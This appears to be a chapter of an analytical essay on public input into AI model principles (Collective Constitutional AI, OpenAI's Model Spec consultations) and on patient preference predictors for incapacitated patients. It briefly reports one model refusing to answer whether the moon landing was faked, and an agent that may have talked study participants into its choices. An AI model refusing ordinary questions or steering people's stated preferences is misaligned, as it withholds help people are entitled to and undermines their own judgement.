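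Developers still have to decide how the model behaves by default. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on paid raters who choose the better of two answers. Many versions turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as the kidney researchers did. The resulting values are spread over thousands of choices, which makes them hard for anyone outside the company to see.

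In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced an alternative called Constitutional AI. The developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to provocative questions using these principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. It then produces pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better. These judgements replace the raters' choices about harm. The public could write a constitution. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, the public can also read one and debate it much more easily than raters' choices.

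### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used public input to write rules for a language model. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States through a survey company, choosing them to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race.

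The researchers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. People who have never heard of chatbots can still be affected by them, for example if an employer rejects their job application because of one.

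Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Unlike the Habermas Machine, Polis does not draft anything. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on 30 before writing one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

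The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, since people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The others covered a range of views: one was that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, and another was that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, because only the first few voters were likely to see them. But the examples could have influenced what those voters wrote, and so what later voters read.

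After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, and reworded unclear ones where they could. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because new principles could not give the model that ability. This was a sensible engineering decision in 2023, but it removed a serious question about how AI should behave, similar to that of the smart speaker that detects a danger. Many models can now send messages through other software, so a repeat of the exercise would have to let people vote on that statement.

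### How Polis finds statements that different groups share

Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, with a column for each statement. Principal component analysis turns these rows into positions on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups by assigning each person to the nearest centre and adjusting the centres until they stop moving. The groups are based on how people vote, so nobody has to name a party or an identity. The software found two groups. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants.

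To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together. The estimate for one group, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues define it in *Polis* (2021), is

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers keep agreement with a statement from looking certain when very few people have voted on it. If three people have voted and all three agree, the estimate is 80% instead of 100%.

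Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on two statements. The first statement gets 90 agreements in one group and 20 in the other, so it scores 91/102 × 21/102, or about 0.18. The second gets 55 in each group and scores 56/102 × 56/102, or about 0.30. Both have 110 supporters, so they would tie on a simple count. Multiplying gives the second a higher score because strong support in one group cannot make up for weak support in the other.

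*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is true only in a weak sense, because a bare majority could not have put a statement into the constitution. A statement's score was the product of its estimated support in each of the two groups, and the lowest score accepted was 0.723. Every accepted statement therefore had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups, or at least about 85% if the groups supported it equally.

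However, the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of participants are blind but vote like everyone else on most statements, they will be scattered across both groups, and a rule that all of them oppose could still score about 0.9. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. Support of 85% in each of two groups gives 0.72, but in each of four it gives 0.52, so a cut-off that is reasonable for an exercise with two groups may be far too strict for one with more.

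Participants mostly agreed with one another. The median statement scored 0.70, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could cross partisan divides. Some of the agreement probably arose because the statements were so general. Two people can agree that an AI should be respectful but disagree about whether it may contradict a user's religious beliefs. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest showing participants examples of what a model would write.

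*Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a method in which members of the public state the aims and experts write the detailed rules for achieving them. This gives the public less to do but may suit a subject like mental health, where people know how they want a chatbot to behave toward them but not which replies are safe.

### From statements to principles

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They say that no cut-off was objectively right and that they chose this one to make the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk that training would fail. They merged similar statements, then rewrote each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

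This rewording was light. It probably mattered more that every principle counted equally, whether it had barely passed or had nearly everyone's support, and that nobody asked participants which principle should take priority when two conflict. The model had to resolve such conflicts without guidance from them. Like the pantry clients in Pittsburgh, participants could influence which considerations counted but not how much weight each one got.

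The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on forbidding bad behaviour. Most of the public principles seem to have been participants' own ideas, though one closely followed Asimov's first law of robotics.

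### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including data and settings. They paid people to talk to two models at once and choose the better reply, then used their choices to calculate Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Test of general knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
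| School mathematics problems | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Elo rating for helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Elo rating for harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

Only the last row of the table shows a significant difference, and it is barely significant. The paper calls this measure harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another. If it means harmlessness, raters preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles in about 53% of comparisons (calculated from the ratings), so the public's principles may have made the model very slightly less safe.

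The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, including age, race and disability. The test describes situations with too little information to answer the questions about them, and measures how often a model relies on stereotypes instead. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility.

Another test compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys. The public model matched every political group's views slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. People can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a developer who made a model copy the public's opinions would not be giving the public what it asked for.

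The public model gave fuller answers to questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists say it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written questions meant to bring out differences, so such examples show that the models could differ in this way but not how often they did.

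The experiment shows that changing the principles can change a model's behaviour, but it does not show that the public had to write them. Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves, and a fairer test of public authorship would have let staff revise their constitution with the same aims. The researchers also did not measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

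These models are now obsolete, and the exercise had a modest effect on the company's products. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle based on the public's input, that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. It said it had sought comments on the document from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Consulting experts may well improve such a document, but it serves a different purpose from consulting a representative sample of the public.

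### OpenAI asks about answers instead of principles

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec, a document it first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger attempt to use public views that followed in August 2025.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 requests that a user might make, on subjects where people were likely to disagree about the ideal reply, and did not ask them to read the Spec. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to represent different opinions about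 how to answer.

The design avoids one weakness of the Polis exercise, because ranking actual replies reveals disagreements that a vote on "be respectful" would hide. But participants can express a preference only if the available replies differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, finds that models' replies are usually so alike that choosing between them doesn't reveal some of the main ways people's values differ around the world. Prompting a model to produce deliberately contrasting replies, much as OpenAI did, gave better results in the study.

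The Spec doesn't rank replies, so to compare it with people's rankings, OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model and told the model to rank the same replies by the Spec's standards. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

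Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranker's earlier training rather than from the Spec, so the figure should not be taken as an endorsement of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Having it rank the replies without the Spec would be a simple and useful check, because any agreement due to that training would remain.

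OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' stated reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read the answers of a million people. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

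### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and other product plans. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, one adopted change concerned political content. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new wording clarifies that this means content for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the rule is the same for every politician, party and topic.

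This clarified the existing policy but didn't give participants much new. Many had also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* now forbids using its products to create individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one.

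OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the change. A participant who ranks replies to one request is thinking about one user who wants help with a leaflet. The danger comes from millions of such leaflets, each written to exploit its reader's fears, and nothing in the task would have prompted participants to consider this. OpenAI says that they judged each case in isolation. The obvious remedy is to explain the wider risk and ask whether people still want the change.

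A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but needed more research and product work first. Less than two months later, it announced that it would allow such content. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision, saying the company was not "the moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, Fortune, 2025). In March 2026, after two delays, the company shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to pushback from staff, investors and advisors.

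Staff, advisers and investors were able to stop a policy that many survey participants had supported, and the participants had no comparable way to defend it. Shelving the policy may still have been the right decision. Nothing in the reports suggests the survey played any part in either decision.

### Public input in 2026

OpenAI later published more of its participants' input. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. OpenAI supplied some of the criteria and participants wrote others. Participants rated each one from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). For a request from a manager who asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, one criterion is to warn him about the legal penalties and another is to challenge the stereotype behind his question.

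The researchers released the data in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. The shorter one keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants, which is predictable because a minority's criterion will usually drop out if it conflicts with a more popular one.

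To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. When one reply scored higher than another, an individual participant preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. They therefore predicted the group's overall preferences fairly well, but were a poor guide to any one participant's.

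Hitzig and colleagues describe the data as a way to diagnose how models behave and to debate what they should do. They stress that the criteria represent the participants, "not OpenAI", and do not commit the company to following the criteria. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a general account of its methods, OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. Feedback alone would not be enough for that, because a company that is free to reject the public's answers still controls the decision.

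### Consultation by a company

People who see these exercises as a route to democratic control can point to progress. In 2022 hardly anyone outside a laboratory could influence a model's principles, but by 2024 a thousand members of the public had written a whole set of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their data, which is more than Allegheny County offered the parents it scored. A critic who dislikes the cut-off of 0.723 can therefore choose another and see which statements would have been included.

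Sceptics reply that the company still chooses the questions and edits the answers. Anthropic's researchers moderated the statements, merged them and decided how many to use. OpenAI selected the requests, the ranker and the final wording. Huang and colleagues list many of these choices and say they tried to keep their own views out of them. Someone has to make such choices in any consultation, and publishing each step is a decent safeguard against bias.

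A harder objection to answer is that the public was consulted about only one part of the process. Participants helped decide how politely a chatbot should speak, but not whether the company should release it, what data it should learn from or who should profit. Huang and colleagues worry that their method could distract from such decisions. Both exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, notes that the provider, not the people surveyed, kept final authority.

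Polis can feed into a binding decision when an institution agrees to act on the result. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival*, a 2024 research paper, describes how more than 4,000 people in Taiwan used Polis for four weeks to discuss how to regulate Uber, and legislators then adopted the results. About 52,000 people took an active part online in the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, but its 49 proposals led to no clear legislative response. Before the conference began, twelve member states had insisted that it should create no legal obligations.

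The same researchers argue that participation with no visible effect on policy causes frustration and distrust. If they are right, a company that surveys the public every year but adopts only what it already wanted may be trusted less than one that never asked. A developer could reduce this risk by promising in advance to adopt any principle that passes a stated threshold, or to publish its reasons for each refusal. The second promise would be easy to make, and OpenAI did part of what it would require when it explained two of its refusals.

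### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that more participation is better and offers five objections to calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use.

He first denies that AI as such creates a demand for this kind of democratic legitimacy. A state needs its citizens' consent because it can coerce them, but a company choosing a chatbot's tone coerces nobody. This objection works well for tone but less well for a housing score, because the county that uses the score is part of the state. A general-purpose model falls somewhere in between, and becomes more like the housing score when public agencies begin to rely on it.

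His second objection is that participation duplicates existing institutions, such as legislatures, regulators and courts. His third is that it takes time and money, which leads to injustice because some people can spare less of these than others. San Francisco's parents had this problem with school tours. But casting 38 votes on a website takes minutes, so this objection is stronger against year-long projects like the one in Pittsburgh than against a paid online survey.

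Himmelreich also argues that participation is morally short-sighted, because participants can overlook moral problems or create new ones. Political targeting is a fair example, because participants judged individual replies and missed the danger of using them at scale. Finally, he thinks participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. If a system discriminates against disabled people, they are owed one that does not, regardless of the results of a public survey.

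He concludes that societies should instead improve the democratic quality of the institutions that make and carry out collective decisions. de Troya and colleagues cite him to support working with bodies that already protect affected people, as they did with the Dutch ombudsmen. Such bodies often have powers that survey participants lack, such as making an organisation hand over documents.

Himmelreich's objections give campaigners a strong reason to put most of their effort into winning a law that binds every developer, rather than a place in one developer's survey. They are a weaker argument against the surveys themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI will write rules for their models anyway and will write better ones if they know what people want. Public input can also help legislators, who have little other evidence of how ordinary people would like a chatbot to answer. The objections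 count most against a company that offers a survey as a substitute for regulation.

His claim that participation is redundant also depends on where someone lives. An American who dislikes how a model behaves can vote for a representative who might regulate the company, but a Kenyan has no vote in the country where the company trains the model. A Dutch ombudsman has no mandate over a developer in California. Other governments can regulate what companies sell in their territory, but a small country has little leverage over a company that could leave its market. Consultation may therefore be the only formal way for many people abroad to influence how a model behaves.

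### Whether Americans can answer for everyone

Huang and colleagues say they chose the American public for Anthropic's exercise partly because several members of the team lived in the United States and knew it well. They do not claim that the results hold elsewhere, or even that their participants expressed the will of Americans. They argue that a developer should name the public it has consulted so that nobody mistakes one country's answers for everyone's. This is honest, but the exercise still left out people in other countries where Anthropic sells its models.

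A national sample can represent people elsewhere to the extent that they want the same things, but one country's votes can't show whether they do. Agreement is likely on some principles, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to invent facts. It is much less likely on what a model may say about religion, sex or politics, where laws and customs vary. Sexual and political content were also among the areas where OpenAI's participants disagreed most with the Spec.

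OpenAI did better by recruiting in 19 countries, but its sample was still far from representative of the world. About a third of participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Requiring participants to read English skewed the sample further, because Kenyans or Chileans who read it well are likely to be richer and more educated than their compatriots. Some researchers would fill such gaps with simulated respondents, but simulating people also requires evidence about them.

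One of the requests in *CoVal* is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to avoid moral or religious comment, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter list of criteria includes a neutral tone, cited facts and a mention of gender equality, but leaves out religion. This may be sensible, but each request had only about 17 participants on average, and few of them probably knew rural Senegal. A Senegalese woman in a polygynous marriage might have asked for something that none of them thought of.

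Applying the Polis score to countries would not solve this in its present form. If twenty countries each count as a group and 85% of people in each support a principle, multiplying the estimates gives a score of about 0.04. To reach the 0.723 threshold that Anthropic's researchers used, a principle would need over 98% support in every country. A developer could instead require, say, 70% support in each country. This would still protect each country from being outvoted by the others without making agreement almost impossible, but minorities within a country would remain as exposed as before.

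Principles that failed this test could vary from place to place. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. This would suit questions that affect only the user, such as how formal a reply should be, but it is riskier when the answer affects other people. If most users in one country are happy for a model to write insults about an ethnic minority, a local default would allow this. The people insulted, who might live in that country or just across the border, also have a stake in the default, but a survey of satisfied users would leave them out.

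## Patients who can no longer decide: predicting what they would want

Unlike most people whom a survey leaves out, an unconscious patient cannot speak for herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops one morning at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has damaged her brain. Six months later she depends on a feeding tube and is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but showing no awareness. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue treatment. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

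Most people never write an advance directive, a document in which they state how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Even a careful directive may not cover the situation that arises.

### Two standards for deciding

Under substituted judgment, the person deciding for a patient tries to make the choice the patient would have made, while under the best-interests standard they choose what would be best for the patient. The two can conflict. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily and would have refused a transfusion, substituted judgment requires doctors to withhold the blood, but a doctor who considered only her health would give it. Substituted judgment also depends on the patient having once had wishes about such things, so it gives little guidance for a newborn baby or an animal.

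If a patient has not chosen someone to decide for them, most American states direct doctors to the patient's relatives in a fixed order (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007). The relatives are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decisions to be made in the patient's best interests, but the decision-maker must consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values, so the two standards overlap.

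Relatives also mix the standards. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates (the medical term for these proxies) focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### How often relatives are right

Researchers cannot check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, so they test people who can still answer. A patient says, for example, whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she were in a coma after a stroke, and a relative separately guesses her answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The relatives and other surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates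 chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes a 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's preferences predicted them more accurately, so it may be too early to conclude that these discussions don't help.

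Some errors may come less from ignorance than from relatives' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. A man who would accept treatment with a small chance of recovery may too readily assume that his wife would too.

A high percentage can also hide poor knowledge of the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The proxies were right 96% of the time, because nearly everyone chose the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and the proxies identified only one of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

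κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here 195 of the 200 patients and 195 of the 200 proxies chose the drug. If patients and proxies had answered independently at those rates, they would still have agreed about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

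### Predicting from other people's choices

If relatives do little better than guessing what most people want, a computer might predict a patient's wishes as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) tested a simple rule based on opinion research, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than the review's 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule could handle were easier.

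In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller version called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* summarises its design. Researchers would survey a large number of people about what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record characteristics such as age, religion and education, along with general attitudes and relevant experiences. They would use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors would then enter the details of a patient like S and get an estimate, for instance that 80% of similar people would refuse the feeding tube.

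Shalowitz and colleagues had already suggested three ways to use such an estimate. Relatives could consider it when making the decision, the estimate could replace their judgement, or people could choose between these two approaches in an advance directive. Many people never write a directive, so the third option would still need a default for them.

### How a better average can fail a minority

Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey of 1,311 American adults in which 75% would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose 100 patients are in such a coma, and 75 of them would want treatment to stop and the other 25 would want it to continue. The other numbers in this example are invented.

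A predictor with no further information about these patients recommends stopping treatment for all of them. A better one also uses the fact that 20 of them belong to a religious community whose members tend to want treatment. Of these 20, 14 would want to continue and 6 would not. The better predictor recommends continuing for all 20 and stopping for everyone else.

| Who predicts | Correct for the 75 who would stop | Correct for the 25 who would continue | Correct overall |
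|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 53 | 15 | 68 |
| Simple predictor | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Predictor that knows religion | 69 | 14 | 83 |

The simple predictor is more accurate than the relatives, but it is wrong about every patient who would want to live on. Adding religion raises the number of correct predictions to 83 and helps most of the believers. However, the predictor is then wrong about the six who disagree with their community and about 11 patients outside the community who would want to live on, perhaps for reasons no survey asked about.

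Consulting the relatives as well does not necessarily protect the minority. Relatives would ask to continue treatment for 37 patients, of whom 15 (41%) want this. A doctor who knew these figures and cared only about the most likely answer would overrule all 37 families.

Doctors can stop treatment later if they learn that the patient would have refused it, but they cannot reverse a death. A hospital could therefore require, say, 90% certainty before it stops treatment based on a prediction. The simple predictor would never reach that level for these patients, so the decision would go back to the family.

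### A model trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, partly to help people whose preferences differ from those of similar people. It would be a language model trained further on text by or about one patient. The text might include emails, blog posts, medical records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors. While they are well, people could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, and friends and relatives could add what they know. Developers could make the model rely more on answers to medical questions than on shopping history by training it on those answers more often.

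The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how much of the decision she would want to leave to her family, and how certain she would be about both. For S, it might predict from her writing that she would want the feeding tube even if most young women would not.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn that, despite the extra training, a language model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data and so wrongly attribute them to a patient with unusual preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that developers can adjust how strongly the personal text counts, and that only experiments can show whether this is enough.

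### What the tests have found

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and their colleagues built their own predictors using other machine-learning methods. They used data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital is likely to have, and a third used more information about each person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

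*Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, a separate analysis of the Swiss survey, reports that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation. The two samples may differ somewhat, but predicting "yes" for everyone would presumably be right about 65% of the time, and the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate. If many partners did worse than this simple rule, outperforming them did not require much accuracy.

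Only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want resuscitation. A predictor trained on these answers would learn some choices that people might change after hearing the actual survival rate.

Tests of language models have been smaller or more artificial. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 some of the choices of 50 simulated cancer patients, generated from real patients' answers, and it predicted their other choices with about 70% accuracy. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up on kidney transplants, notes that the earlier work used patients with similar preferences and left open whether a model can predict the choices of people whose preferences differ. A personalised predictor would matter most for those people.

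In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a software agent to make decisions for them. Each went through five medical scenarios, and nine changed at least one stated preference along the way, for example about the goals of their care. The agent and the participants agreed 86.7% of the time. Asia Research News reports in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that one of the researchers warned against treating this as a measure of success, because participants might simply have gone along with the agent. In about 12% of cases, the agent disagreed with a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning.

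As with the shift workers who accepted their learned models, people's agreement afterwards does not show whether the agent helped them discover what they wanted or talked them into it. Researchers should record people's choices before the agent offers an opinion, and ask them again some weeks later.

Earp and colleagues cite a larger study outside medicine as encouraging. An AI interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, and a language model used each transcript to predict that person's answers to a social survey. The predictions matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that about 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most relatives achieve.

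That comparison is too generous, because 85% is a ratio. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who ran the study, report that the model matched about 69% of participants' original answers, and that participants repeated about 81% of those answers themselves. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%. Many of the survey's questions offered more than two answers, so 69% is harder to reach there than on a yes-or-no question about resuscitation. The result still gives no reason to expect a model to predict 85% of patients' treatment choices correctly.

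### What patients and relatives want

The interview study *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes earlier research as finding strong support for these predictors among patients. Earp and colleagues also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what the patient wants. Their answers might have been different if they had also heard how often a predictor would be wrong.

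The same study included interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, and the other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. But the interviewees thought they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

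Patients and relatives therefore support different versions of the tool. A patient who wants her own wishes followed may need protection from a relative who would ignore an unwelcome prediction. The relatives' fear about money should also be addressed, since a hospital that pays for a patient's care should not control the software that predicts whether she would want it. Having an independent body run the predictor would help, and that body could publish the error rates for each minority group.

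Neither group seems willing to leave the decision to a machine. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, members of hospitals' patient and family councils rated the idea of AI making treatment decisions on its own 1.38 out of 5 on average. Only about 20 members took part, almost all of them white, and the question was about AI in general rather than preference prediction.

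### Whether a statistic can respect a patient

Some philosophers object to the original predictor even if it is accurate. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compares its predictions to naked statistical evidence in law. Suppose 90 of the 100 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying. A court would not convict one of the 100 on that figure alone, although the verdict would be 90% likely to be right. Similarly, the choices of other young women do not seem to be a reason that S herself had for refusing treatment.

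The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a court can acquit when it lacks evidence about the individual, but a hospital has no neutral option, since continuing to feed S is also a decision. If most people like her would have hated it, her doctors should want to know. Earp and colleagues add that nobody would object to a relative who correctly reported what a patient wanted without understanding why, and they think demanding more of software would be a double standard.

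Patients may care which facts a predictor uses. A woman might accept a prediction based on her religion but resent one based on her race or her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose the sources in advance, or refuse a predictor altogether, but predictors are meant mainly for people who did not plan ahead. Relatives could give permission for them, although a patient might not have wanted either her husband or a computer to go through her emails.

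The personalised version avoids much of the objection about statistics but raises another, which Marchegiani makes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026). If a patient's writing contains clear evidence of her wishes, relatives and doctors can read it for themselves. If it does not, it is hard to see how a model could find her wishes in it.

Earp and colleagues offer an example that partly answers this. A model's output might mention that in 1990 a man emailed a friend, after the friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live in such a state. Few families could search through decades of emails for that message, so the software would be useful even though the evidence is plain once found. But a search tool would be enough, since it would show the family the email and let them check that it was real and judge it for themselves. The case for a prediction is stronger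 when the evidence is scattered across many small hints, but it is then also harder to tell whether the model has interpreted them correctly.

### Whether past wishes should bind

Someone's views may change between writing an email and falling ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay the same, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. The same problem affects relatives' predictions and advance directives, so it isn't an argument against software in particular. These changes limit how accurate any prediction can be, and recent evidence should count for more than an opinion from twenty years ago.

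A harder problem arises when the patient is conscious and now seems to want something different. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could not remember his name but seemed cheerful and enjoyed painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she got after developing dementia. He argued they should respect it, because people have an interest in how their life goes as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this would deny a contented woman treatment for the sake of values she no longer holds.

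An accurate predictor would make Margo's case more difficult, because doctors would know what she used to want but not whether those wishes should outweigh her present interests. S's case is simpler in this respect because she has no present experiences that anyone knows of, so nothing obvious conflicts with her past wishes.

*Substituted Judgment* (Torke, Alexander and Lantos, 2008) goes further and argues that the evidence undermines the moral basis of substituted judgment. It proposes relying instead on the patient's best interests, or on a decision that fits the patient's life story. Both still require someone to know the patient, and more than one decision can fit the same life story. S's husband and parents, for example, could each sincerely tell her story in a way that supports their own view.

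Earp and colleagues accept a narrower correction. They say a predictor should aim for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it because, for instance, she was terrified of needles. This aim is sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with what someone says she would choose, but they have no such record of her deeper values, and a developer could defend any wrong prediction by claiming that the patient's actual answer didn't reflect them.

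### What happens to the relatives

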